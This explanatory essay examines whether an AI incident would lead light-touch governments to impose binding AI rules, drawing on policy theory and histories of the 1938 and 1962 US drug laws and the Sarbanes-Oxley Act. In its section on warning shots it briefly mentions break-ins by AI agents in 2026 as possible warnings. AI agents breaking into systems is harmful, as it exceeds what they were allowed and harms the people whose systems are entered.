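# Crisis-driven regulation and whether AI incidents would end light-touch AI regimes

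## What are crisis-driven regulation and light-touch AI regimes?

Crisis-driven regulation is the adoption of new binding rules in response to a disaster, scandal or other shock. One American example is the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. In *How did the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act come about?*, the US Food and Drug Administration calls the deaths of scores of patients from an untested medicine the "tipping point" for that law. Another is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. A light-touch regime relies on voluntary commitments, existing law and limited disclosure instead of binding safety duties or prior approval. At the start of 2026, the national governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia all took roughly this approach to artificial intelligence (AI).

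Even if strict rules usually follow disasters, a society that keeps its AI rules light and plans to tighten them after the first serious incident takes a risk. The incident may produce no rules or poor ones, or it may be a catastrophe, meaning harm so large or irreversible that later regulation cannot repair it. The argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows which harms will matter most, and a rule written too early may burden useful products while missing the real danger.

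### Tragedy and capture

Political scientists call the belief that disasters produce regulation the "tragedy" account. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) quotes Lawrence Rothenberg's summary of it, in which a dramatic event shows what an unobstructed market can do, public opinion hardens, and elected officials respond with regulation. Almost any shocking event can play this role. Carpenter and Sin list Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, which made it easier to pass the food and drug law of 1906, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the birth defects that emerged slowly after the sedative thalidomide came into wide use.

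They are wary of the story they summarise. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, quote them as saying that the idea is so widely held that it "remains virtually unexamined" in empirical and historical work. A statute passed after a disaster may be partly a response to it, or may already have been in progress, and the timing alone cannot show which. Balleisen and colleagues do not claim that every crisis brings new rules or that all new rules come from crises. They chose cases in which regulation did, typically, change after a crisis. Such cases can show how a crisis influences a legislature, but not how often crises have any effect.

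The economist George Stigler set out the rival account in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), arguing that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers have identified it with the idea ever since. Stigler acknowledged that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurt the industry they cover, but he thought they were exceptional and that his theory explained them too.

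An essay in ProMarket, which ran a series for the article's fiftieth anniversary, flatly rejects the generalisation that industry acquires regulation. On this view, regulation comes about in many ways, and it nearly always matters a great deal whether regulators believe a rule will do good, so it is important to know where their beliefs come from and whose information they trust.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the capture argument to AI and uses it to argue against hasty regulation. Lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from a technological threat may create a slower danger, in which rules gradually drift towards the preferences of a few large companies. The conditions for this are unusually strong in AI, where the technology changes fast, companies know far more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated.

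The two accounts can be compatible, since a disaster may explain when a law passes while industry explains much of what the law contains. If so, a government that plans to regulate after an incident is relying on the incident to produce a law, and on that law being good even though it is drafted in a hurry with the help of the companies that understand the technology.

### From an event to a law

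In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon published the most widely used description of how an event becomes a law. He built on an older model of organisations as "garbage cans". Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon's version has three streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that people want government to deal with. The policy stream holds proposals, many of them drafted long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of party strength, interest groups and the national mood as elected officials read it.

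Each stream develops mostly independently of the others. Occasionally a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, and major change becomes possible for a while. Kingdon called this a policy window, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress that it is often brief.

Slow-moving statistics can open a window, and so can a focusing event: a sudden, visible, harmful event that draws public and political attention to a problem. Kingdon used the term loosely, for anything from a disaster to a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, tightened it so that researchers could measure it. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, give his definition, which has several parts:

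- the event is sudden and relatively rare;
- it does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm;
- the harm is, or could be, concentrated on a definable place or community;
- policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

Birkland speaks of a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will hold.

The wreck of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska in 1989 shows how the parts work together. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation, so there were proposals in the policy stream but not enough agreement in the politics stream to pass them. After the spill, the deadlock broke and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, attributes much of the spill's force to television, which showed the whole country pictures of oiled wildlife and a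 spoiled wilderness. He doubts that the same spill in an industrial harbour would have shocked people as much.

The example makes the theory look somewhat stronger than it is, because everything needed for change was in place. Birkland does not guarantee that an event will bring policy change, or any change at all. He writes that events can break deadlocks and speed up existing trends, but do not by themselves create new politics. Opponents of change also know that windows for change close, so they try to slow the process until alarm gives way to a discussion of costs.

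The definition also leaves out a great deal. DeLeo and colleagues tested it on COVID-19 and found that the pandemic profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the press but was not a focusing event in the classic sense. Experts had expected a pandemic, it unfolded over months, and it was not concentrated in one place. A single dramatic failure of an AI system could meet the definition, but an AI harm that built up through thousands of small cases would not, for much the same reasons.

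### Four light-touch governments at the start of 2026

In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The order aims for a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and most of its provisions concern state AI laws. It creates a task force to challenge these laws in court, requires a federal list of onerous ones, and withholds some broadband funding from states with such laws.

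The British government once planned to go further. An earlier ministerial answer, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, refers to proposals on powerful AI models that would build on voluntary commitments from two international summits. In a written answer of 19 January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan would not give a date for an AI bill and said existing rules should govern the vast majority of systems at the point of use.

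Japan has a light-touch statute devoted to AI. The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), as published by Japanese Law Translation, requires businesses to cooperate with government measures and provides for the state to issue guidelines and advice, but it has no penalty clause. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the omission was deliberate. It fits the goal stated in the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* of making Japan the friendliest country in which to develop and use AI.

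Australia moved from a stricter plan towards a light regime. In 2024 its government was exploring mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025) instead builds on existing law, adding voluntary guidance and a new AI Safety Institute that will monitor and test systems and advise existing regulators.

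These regimes still use law to address known harms to identifiable victims. Narayan also announced a new criminal offence for companies that supply tools for making fake nude images, Australia has enforceable industry codes for online safety, and Trump exempted state child-safety laws from the federal override he asked his advisers to draft. But the four national governments had not placed a general safety duty on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

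Three of the four coupled the light regime with a promise to revisit it. Narayan said the government would "not hesitate to act" where evidence showed a need. The Australian plan commits ministers to respond to challenges as they arise, and the Japanese Act contains a review clause. So these countries' official policy is to tighten later if needed, and their safety depends on whether that works. The promises are vague. Narayan did not say what evidence would suffice, and the Japanese clause sets no date. Trump's order makes no such promise. It instructs the head of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard.

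### A ladder of responses

After an incident, governments nearly always do something, and it is easy to mistake activity for regulation. The possible responses form a ladder.

| Step | Response | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention and bills | Hearings, inquiries, draft laws |
| 2 | Voluntary accords | Public commitments that companies may abandon without legal penalty |
| 3 | Binding disclosure and incident reporting | A duty to publish safety information, or to tell an authority about serious failures |
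| 4 | Binding audits or standards | A duty to admit outside inspectors or to meet a technical requirement, like the double hulls that US law came to demand of oil tankers |
| 5 | Power to approve or halt | A regulator's power to keep a product off the market, as with new medicines |

A regulatory upgrade begins at the third step. It means a new binding duty on developers or a new legal power for a regulator, so hearings, bills and voluntary accords do not count. Attention and accords sometimes help bring about law, but there are good reasons to exclude them. DeLeo and colleagues observe that school shootings in the United States repeatedly dominate the political agenda but do not often change policy. They add that a new statute does not prove lawmakers have learned anything, since many such laws only give more money to existing programmes.

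The ladder ranks rules by legal force, so a higher step isn't necessarily better. A well-designed reporting duty could do more good than a badly run approval system. Each level of government also has to be placed on the ladder separately. If the Federal Communications Commission adopted a disclosure standard, the federal government would move up to the third step, but the standard would override conflicting state laws, some of which might have required more of developers.

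### Early enough and clear enough

Waiting for an incident before regulating can succeed only if the incident comes early enough for new rules to take effect before any catastrophe. The incident must also be clear enough for people in power to see what happened and what it implies.

"Early enough" is a demanding condition because of regulatory lag, the time between an event and the day the rules it prompted take effect. The *Exxon Valdez* spill led to a statute within about a year and a half, which is quick. But AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) records that the law phased in double hulls for tankers gradually, so its best-known safeguard arrived later than the law. An AI incident would therefore have to precede a catastrophe by this full lag.

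Clarity depends in part on attribution, which means establishing what caused a harm and who is responsible for it. After a frightening event, people may fail to agree on a cause, or they may regulate something other than the cause. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists examples of both from other technologies. COVID-19 killed millions of people and may or may not have come from a laboratory. While that question remained unresolved, the group found some efforts to ban the riskiest virus research but no significant change of policy. Mad cow disease came from cattle feed and had little to do with genetic engineering, yet AI Impacts counts it among the events behind Europe's turn against genetically modified crops. The group warns that it checked some of its entries only lightly, and the causal claim about crops deserves particular caution.

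Writers on AI risk call an event that meets both conditions a "warning shot", but they disagree on what the term covers. Under one definition that AI Impacts collected, a warning shot is a global catastrophe that reduces the risk of an even worse one by raising concern. Other writers use the term as a synonym for "warning sign", meaning any event that raises concern, whether or not it causes harm. This broader definition includes the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which hurt nobody, and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which AI Impacts says caused harm too small to measure.

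A workable definition lies between these. A warning shot is an AI event that makes a much larger future danger credible to decision-makers without being that larger catastrophe. It may cause serious harm or be a near miss, which could have caused serious harm but did not. It need not also be a focusing event, which is defined by the attention it attracts. A fatal accident with a delivery robot could get weeks of news coverage without revealing anything about the dangers of far more capable systems, while an alarming laboratory result might persuade a few specialists of those dangers but never reach the public.

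The argument about waiting depends on how "warning shot" is defined. If only harmful events count, those who expect one are counting on a disaster bad enough to make a legislature act but small enough to recover from. If harmless events also count, warnings should come sooner and more often, and some would say the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 already were such warnings. The doubt is then whether anyone with the power to make rules will act on them.

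## How did disasters produce US drug law and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, the drug amendments of 1962 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 are standard examples of laws that followed a disaster. In all three cases, reformers had been at work well before the disaster. To judge what each disaster contributed, it helps to know which proposals existed before it and what Congress still refused to do afterwards.

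### The drug bill before the Elixir deaths

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 allowed federal officials to act against adulterated or mislabelled medicines that were already on sale. It did not require manufacturers to test new drugs for safety, and selling a toxic one was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew about these gaps and put together an exhibit of products the law had failed to stop, which a reporter named the "American Chamber of Horrors". The FDA's own history of the period mentions an eyelash dye that blinded some women, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users, and a worthless diabetes remedy called Banbar.

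Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, began the effort to replace the 1906 law in the spring of 1933. The law professor Cavers describes what followed in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, and he admits that having helped draft the first bill makes him a biased judge. Most of the bill's ideas came from FDA officials who had spent years trying to enforce the old law. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill on 12 June 1933 and later confessed that he had not read all of it.

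The drafters kept the FDA as a policing body that looked for violations after the fact. Cavers thought a licensing system would have protected consumers far better, if it had been feasible. But he believed Congress would not have accepted anything so ambitious, and he doubted that scientists and administrators were ready to run it. So even the strongest version of the reform bill, before industry weakened it, contained no general requirement to prove a drug safe before selling it.

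Even this bill met fierce opposition. The affected industries had businesses in every congressional district, and publishers feared for their advertising revenue. Cavers found that in five years the *New York Times* apparently put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. President Roosevelt favoured the reform but never gave it priority. Copeland made repeated concessions, and in 1934 he removed from the bill the power to set several quality grades for a food, which had particularly alarmed magazines that advertised branded goods.

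The bill nevertheless came close to passing. The Senate approved a version in May 1935 and the House approved its own in June 1936. The two chambers then disagreed over whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) should police advertisements for food and drugs. Copeland hurriedly drafted a compromise, and the House voted it down 190 to 70. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, but the House had not acted on it by the end of the year.

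### Elixir Sulfanilamide

On 11 October 1937, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that patients had died after taking an unfamiliar liquid medicine. Ballentine (1981), an FDA staff writer, reconstructs the events in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. The medicine contained sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely for some time as a tablet or powder. That June, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally found in antifreeze. The laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill sent out 633 shipments. Nobody had tested it for toxicity, although a few animal experiments or a search of the medical journals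 would have revealed the danger.

Almost all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles. They and their helpers recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons Massengill had made. The rest killed 105 people, 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Cavers, writing soon after the Act passed, knew of at least 73 deaths and perhaps more than 90.

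The FDA could seize the medicine only because of its name. "Elixir" implied an alcoholic solution, and the product contained no alcohol, so the label was false. Ballentine writes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal authority to make sure the drug was recovered.

People could have interpreted the deaths in more than one way. The company's owner said his firm had met a legitimate demand, made no manufacturing error and bore no responsibility. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, presented the company's mistake as an example of what the law permitted every company to do. He complained that his agency had to proceed on a "technical and trivial" charge, and he listed other medicines that had killed, blinded or poisoned people, including dinitrophenol and preparations containing radium.

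The Secretary of Agriculture took the same position in an official report on the deaths. According to *Drugs that will take little lives*, an article from the British medical defence organisation MDDUS, the report described the deaths as an avoidable tragedy that called for a change in the law. The report also reproduced a bereaved mother's letter to Roosevelt.

Carpenter and Sin studied the 1938 Act in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, and Carpenter later wrote a long history of the FDA. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review from the libertarian Reason Foundation, credits that history with carefully documenting how FDA officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence. Campbell's statement fits this description, since he had been pressing for a stronger law before anyone took the elixir. That does not make his diagnosis wrong, because the law did lack a safety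 requirement. But it helped that a senior official could tell Congress within weeks how to interpret the deaths and what to do about them.

### What the deaths added to the 1938 Act

Copeland responded with a short separate bill that barred from interstate commerce any drug not generally recognised as safe, unless the company held a finding from the Secretary of Agriculture that the drug was "not unsafe for use". Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a fuller version, which the House committee added to the main bill. Cavers calls the tragedy "directly responsible" for this addition. He also thinks it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills, because they would mainly have given the FDA a better ground for seizing the medicine afterwards. The deaths therefore exposed a gap in the reformers' proposals as well as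 in the 1906 Act.

The new clause changed the agency's job. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995), a medical history, describes a shift from a policing agency that confiscated adulterated drugs to a regulator that increasingly oversaw the evaluation of new ones. The drafters had considered a licensing system politically unattainable in 1933, but in May 1938 the Senate passed Copeland's bill without debate, and the bill set up something close to such a system for new drugs.

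The deaths had much less effect on the rest of the reform. In March 1938, five months after the poisonings, Congress settled the dispute over advertising in the FTC's favour with a separate law, under which most dishonest advertisers still risked little more than an order to stop. Apple growers resented federal limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticide sprays left on fruit. They persuaded the House committee to add a procedure that would have let a single district court block a food or drug regulation nationwide. The Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the old law than accept a new one with that provision, but the House passed it anyway. The growers lost much of what they had gained only when negotiators from the two chambers rewrote the section. Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938.

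The FDA's history says that the public outcry "propelled the bill itself through Congress". Cavers's account casts some doubt on this. He writes that some new law seldom seemed in danger of failing, and that the reformers were mostly fighting to keep it from being an empty one. The end of a dispute over advertising could also explain the timing. That dispute had sunk the bill in 1936, and the House committee reported the bill within about a month of Congress resolving it in March 1938. The deaths may well have sped up the bill, but there is much stronger evidence that they produced the new-drug clause, which turned out to be the most important part of the Act. The clause took effect as soon as Roosevelt signed the Act, a year before most of the other provisions.

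### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The next major reform began with hearings on drug prices, which Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened in December 1959 as chairman of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, the 1938 Act had already created something resembling the present regulatory structure, in which manufacturers had to file a New Drug Application with the FDA. The application had to show that the drug was safe, but not that it worked.

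Kefauver saw efficacy and price as connected, because companies could charge a great deal for a patented new drug that was no better than an older, cheaper one, and neither doctors nor patients had a reliable way to tell. His bill of April 1961 would have required proof of efficacy and, to lower prices directly, made companies license their patented drugs to competitors after three years. The industry fought the patent provision hardest. In June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee removed it and weakened much of the rest, and the reform Kefauver wanted then had little chance of passing.

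Meanwhile, the 1938 clause was keeping thalidomide off the American market. The William S. Merrell Company had applied in September 1960 to sell the sedative, which was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, repeatedly found the evidence of safety inadequate and asked for more. Doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and its manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961. Merrell gave up its American application a few months later.

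Congress did not react to the news from Germany, and the issue reached the wider American public only on 15 July 1962, when the *Washington Post* reported how Kelsey had held out against the company. Within weeks people were listening to Kefauver's case for a stronger bill, and President Kennedy, who had shown little enthusiasm for the original, now wanted a law. He signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October 1962. Ballentine sees this as a repeat of 1938, when a pending bill was also finally enacted after a drug tragedy.

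The main new requirement of the 1962 law, proof of efficacy, did not quite match the harm thalidomide had done. The drug was unsafe, but as far as anyone knew it worked well as a sedative, so an efficacy requirement would not obviously have kept it off the market. The safety requirement Congress passed in 1938 had kept it off the market in the United States. Congress added the efficacy requirement in 1962 because it was already in Kefauver's unfinished bill when the public became alarmed.

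Some parts of the law responded more directly to thalidomide. While its application was pending, Merrell had given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors to try on their patients, many of whom did not know it was experimental. The amendments tightened federal control over such trials and required doctors, with some exceptions, to obtain patients' consent. They also ended the rule that an application took effect automatically if the FDA failed to object in time.

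The scandal did not help Kefauver on drug prices, where he had started, and compulsory licensing of patents stayed out of the law. A story about deformed babies gave legislators a strong reason to vote for drug safety and, by association, for better evidence about drugs in general, but no particular reason to confront the industry over patents.

Thalidomide was largely a near miss for the United States. A few American babies were affected, but the great majority of victims were in other countries. Congress still acted, which suggests that harm abroad can change the law at home if the public can easily imagine having suffered it too. But the foreign disaster had been known since November, and Americans learned only in July how narrowly they had escaped it.

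### From Enron to a weak House bill

Until 2002, federal securities law mostly regulated what companies disclosed. States set the rules for corporate governance, such as whether directors had to be independent of management and whether a company could lend money to its executives. Stock exchanges added their own listing rules, and accountants largely supervised their own profession.

In the autumn of 2001, the energy company Enron admitted that it had misstated its earnings, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. The scandal destroyed the reputation of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had also earned large consulting fees from Enron. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) traces how Congress responded. Romano, a Yale law professor, is a severe critic of the Act, but the dates and votes in her account do not depend on her opinion of it.

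Ten congressional committees held more than forty hearings related to Enron between December 2001 and February 2003. On 24 April 2002 the Republican-controlled House passed a bill by 334 votes to 90 after a single day of debate. The bill provided for a new body to oversee auditors but left its structure to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets. It largely kept the SEC's existing limits on the consulting work that auditors could do for their clients. It would have required executives to disclose loans from their companies.

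Tougher proposals lost narrowly. A Democratic amendment to make executives certify their company's accounts failed in committee by one vote. The full House voted 219 to 202 against a Democratic substitute bill with a certification rule and stricter limits on auditors. Most Democrats then voted for the Republican bill, since opposing the only reform available would have been hard to explain to voters.

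The Democratic-controlled Senate moved more slowly. Paul Sarbanes, who chaired the banking committee, took until the end of May to write a bill that every Democrat on the committee would accept. He then spent another month winning over Michael Enzi, a Republican and the Senate's only certified public accountant, who wanted practising accountants to have places on the new oversight board. Other Republicans submitted more than a hundred amendments. In early June the *New York Times* reported that enthusiasm in Congress for tougher rules was waning. Tom Daschle, the majority leader, could hope for a vote only some time after the August recess, and opponents thought that the pressure for reform created by Enron's collapse had faded.

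### Why WorldCom mattered

On 26 June 2002, news broke that the telecommunications company WorldCom had hidden billions of dollars of costs. Daschle moved the Sarbanes bill up to July and predicted eighty votes for it. Phil Gramm of Texas, the leading Republican on the committee, had believed the pressure for legislation was over. He still disliked the bill, but he no longer tried to keep it from the floor.

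Debate began on 8 July. By 12 July the Republicans had joined the Democrats in limiting it, partly because they expected to get a bill they liked better in negotiations between the two chambers. But WorldCom filed for bankruptcy just as the negotiations were starting, share prices kept falling, and the Republicans accepted the Senate bill with only minor changes. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, 34 days after the WorldCom story broke.

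The sequence is useful because the same legislators had the same two bills in front of them before and after 26 June. Enron had led to hearings and a modest House bill, but it hadn't been enough to get the tougher bill through the Senate. Senator Jon Corzine, a member of the banking committee, thought that bill would have lost momentum without WorldCom and the other scandals that followed Enron.

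After Enron, a legislator could argue that one dishonest company and one bad auditor had been caught and that the law needed only small repairs. That argument was much harder to make after several large companies had collapsed, which is one reason a second scandal had so much force. Romano cites an analysis of television coverage which found that the networks presented the scandals as a national and systemic problem. Of 613 business stories on the main evening news programmes between January and July 2002, 471 were about corporate scandals, compared with 52 of 489 in the same months of 2001.

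Opposition to the bill also weakened. The accounting industry effectively stopped lobbying after the WorldCom scandal broke. The Business Roundtable, which represents large corporations, supported the Senate bill, while the Chamber of Commerce, which has many small members, opposed it. Romano suggests that large companies could bear the costs more easily and wanted to distance themselves from the companies involved in the scandals. With business divided, Republican senators had little reason to risk angering voters whose pensions were shrinking by opposing the bill.

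It is hard to say how much WorldCom contributed to the Act's passage, because the falling stock market that was shrinking pensions also put pressure on Congress. By late July the main index of large American companies had lost over a third of its value in a year, and congressional elections were due in November. Senators explicitly cited the falling market as a reason to act. Romano concludes that the market was responding to economic fundamentals, not to the legislation, but legislators facing an election could not wait to find out. The scandal might have had less effect in a rising market or in a year without congressional elections.

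### Where the Sarbanes-Oxley provisions came from

Romano describes many of the Act's rules on corporate governance as "recycled ideas". She examines four of them, and they differ in age.

The limits on consulting by auditors had the longest history in Washington. Congress had looked at the issue in the 1970s, and Arthur Levitt took it up as chairman of the SEC in 1999 and 2000. He secured some restrictions, but the accounting profession, with support from both parties in Congress, defeated the tougher ones he wanted. Less than two years later, he and his former chief accountant, Lynn Turner, were advising the Democrats who wrote the new bills. Levitt was what Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, someone who keeps a proposal alive until a policy window opens.

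Independent audit committees, groups of directors who supervise a company's auditors, were also an old idea. The stock exchanges had first required audit committees in the 1970s, after a scandal over payments to foreign officials, and tightened the rules on independence in 1999. Turner told the Senate committee that the exchanges should remove the remaining exceptions, and the bill made independence a legal requirement.

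The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement that executives certify their company's accounts was only partly new. Chief executives already had to sign their company's annual report and were liable for knowingly filing a false one. In March 2002, after the Enron scandal but before WorldCom's, President Bush proposed that they personally vouch for their company's accounts. The SEC imposed a version of this on the largest companies in June. The Act then extended it and added new duties and criminal penalties.

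The ban on loans to executives was added at the last moment. A former SEC chairman, Richard Breeden, had suggested to the Senate committee that companies disclose such loans and get shareholder approval for large ones. Sarbanes asked six other witnesses about the idea. Only one wanted a ban, and Sarbanes chose disclosure for his bill. Then, on 9 July, Bush called on company boards to stop lending to their officers. Three days later Senator Charles Schumer offered an amendment to prohibit the loans, and the Senate accepted it at once, without discussion or a recorded vote.

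Legislators paid little attention to most of these rules. Of the 53 senators who spoke on the bill, only eight mentioned audit committees and six mentioned loans, usually in a list of provisions they supported. Nobody in the House mentioned either. The senators were more interested in criminal penalties, the new overseer for auditors and the limits on consulting. Romano takes this as a sign that the governance rules mattered mainly to specialists, who could attach them to a popular bill while others focused on its other provisions.

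Romano's evidence does not show that the whole Act was old, because she leaves out the oversight board, whose design was a major subject of negotiation after Enron. An old proposal can also be the right response. Andersen's consulting fees at Enron were a fair reason to reconsider a rule that Levitt had wanted before anyone knew of the fraud. Romano's point is stronger for remedies that had little to do with Enron's failure. Her clearest example is from outside the Act. Reformers used the scandal to pass a stalled campaign finance law, although nobody claimed that Enron's political donations had caused its collapse.

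As in the two drug cases, a powerful group still kept a measure out of the law. Companies were paying executives in stock options without counting them as an expense, which made profits look higher. Sarbanes dropped a provision on option accounting from his original draft because members of his own party would not support it, and Senate leaders refused to allow a vote on a similar amendment from John McCain and Carl Levin.

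### How long the laws took

The table shows the time from each event to the president's signature. The earlier harms behind the 1938 Act were scattered poisonings and frauds that the FDA had put on display, so there was no separate first disaster.

| Law | First event | Decisive event | Months to signature | Already drafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 25 June 1938 | None distinct from the Elixir deaths | Reports of Elixir deaths, 11 October 1937 | About 8½ | Most of the Act, but not the requirement to show safety before sale |
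| Kefauver-Harris Amendments, 10 October 1962 | West German withdrawal of thalidomide, November 1961 | American news reports, 15 July 1962 | About 10½ from the first event, 3 from the decisive one | Proof of efficacy, in Kefauver's bill of 1961 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 30 July 2002 | Enron's bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | WorldCom's disclosure, 26 June 2002 | About 8 from the first event, 1 from the decisive one | The Senate committee's bill, including older proposals on auditors and audit committees |

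The disasters won votes for the bills, or at least made opponents lose confidence that they could defeat them. Congress could then act quickly because most of the text had already been written. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law about a month after the WorldCom disclosure because a committee had spent the spring negotiating it. Copeland had introduced the first version of the 1938 Act more than four years before anyone died of the elixir.

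The requirement to show that a new drug was safe is the main exception. It had not been in the reform bill, and Copeland proposed it within a few months of the deaths. But he could add it to a bill that had already been debated for years, and give the new task to an agency that had inspectors, chemists and three decades of experience with the industry. Creating the clause, the rest of the statute and the regulator all at once would have been much harder.

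The months in the table are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a government could regulate AI after an incident if it had no bill ready and no agency able to enforce one. It would need more time to draft a bill and prepare an agency, or it would have to pass whatever text others had already written for their own purposes.

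## How often does regulation follow disaster?

The American laws of 1938, 1962 and 2002 all followed a disaster, which is largely why people study them. But a list of famous laws leaves out the disasters after which legislators did nothing. Before 1938, for example, several dangerous products injured or killed Americans, and Congress left the 1906 Act as it was. Predicting what a government will do after an AI incident requires knowing how often all disasters, including forgotten ones, lead to stronger regulation.

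### Two percentages that are easy to confuse

"Most upgrades followed disasters" does not mean "most disasters lead to upgrades". An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that over several decades a group of countries has 1,000 serious accidents and adopts 50 regulatory upgrades. Of these, 45 come soon after an accident and five do not, and no accident has more than one upgrade to its name. Then:

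- the share of upgrades that followed an accident is 45 / 50 = 90%;
- the share of accidents that an upgrade followed is 45 / 1,000 = 4.5%.

A historian who starts from the laws will find that 90% of upgrades followed an accident, and may call the pattern reliable. Someone wondering whether the law will change after a recent accident needs the share of accidents that were followed by an upgrade, which is 4.5%. Multiplying the first figure by the ratio of upgrades to accidents gives the second: 90% × 50 / 1,000 = 4.5%. If accidents are common and upgrades are rare, nearly all upgrades can follow accidents even though very few accidents are followed by an upgrade.

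Neither figure shows how much the accidents contributed, because governments would have adopted some of the rules anyway. Where accidents happen all the time, nearly every new law comes soon after one, whatever its real cause. Corporate scandals are a real example. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018) found only eight years without a corporate scandal in Japan between 1970 and 2015, and only six in the United Kingdom. Even if the Japanese parliament had passed its company laws on random dates, most of them would have followed a recent scandal.

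A better test compares what governments do after a disaster with what they do at other times. Researchers have tried this for corporate scandals, natural disasters and mass shootings.

### Two centuries of corporate scandals

The accounting researchers Hail, Tahoun and Wang counted 2,244 scandals and 1,081 new regulations in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. They searched newspaper archives, legal records and earlier histories, then asked local experts to check the results. The scandals include false accounts, insider trading, bribery and investment schemes. The regulations are mostly accounting rules and investor protections, but also include some voluntary conventions and self-regulation, which would not count as regulatory upgrades.

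The researchers did not match each rule to a scandal, so dividing one total by the other does not show that half of scandals produce a rule. A single entry in their data can also cover hundreds of companies, as some of the nineteenth-century manias and crashes did.

They instead used a Granger test, in which researchers check whether the past of one series helps to predict another series better than that series' own past does alone. In simplified form, their model for new rules is:

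chance of a new rule this year = F(a × S + b × R + controls)

Here S is the share of the previous three years in which the country had at least one scandal, R is the share in which it adopted at least one rule, and F converts the sum into a probability. The controls include national income, inflation and lasting differences between countries. If *a* is positive, new rules are more likely after years with scandals than after years without them.

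The estimate of *a* was positive. Hail and colleagues calculated that having a scandal in each of the previous three years, rather than none, raised the likelihood of a new rule by 6%. Having a new rule in each of those years, rather than none, raised it by 13%. A country's recent rulemaking therefore predicted the next rule better than its recent scandals did.

The 6% is small on any reading. Countries adopted at least one rule in 21% of the years in the data. Even if the 6% means percentage points, the generous interpretation, an average country would have only about a one in four chance of adopting a new rule the year after three consecutive years of scandal.

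The link is statistically significant for the period after the Second World War as a whole, but not for the years before 1946 or for the years since 1970 taken separately. The paper suggests that scandals and rules have become so frequent since 1970 that few quiet years remain for comparison. Regulators may also now react faster, or the connection may have weakened. The data cannot show which explanation is right.

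The researchers tested each of the 26 countries separately and found a significant link in 14. When they grouped countries by market type, they found the link in emerging markets but not in developed ones, which include all four light-touch countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia). However, they also found it in the group of countries with an English common-law tradition, which includes all of those four except Japan. When they counted only accounting scandals and accounting rules, they found the link only in the model with the fewest controls.

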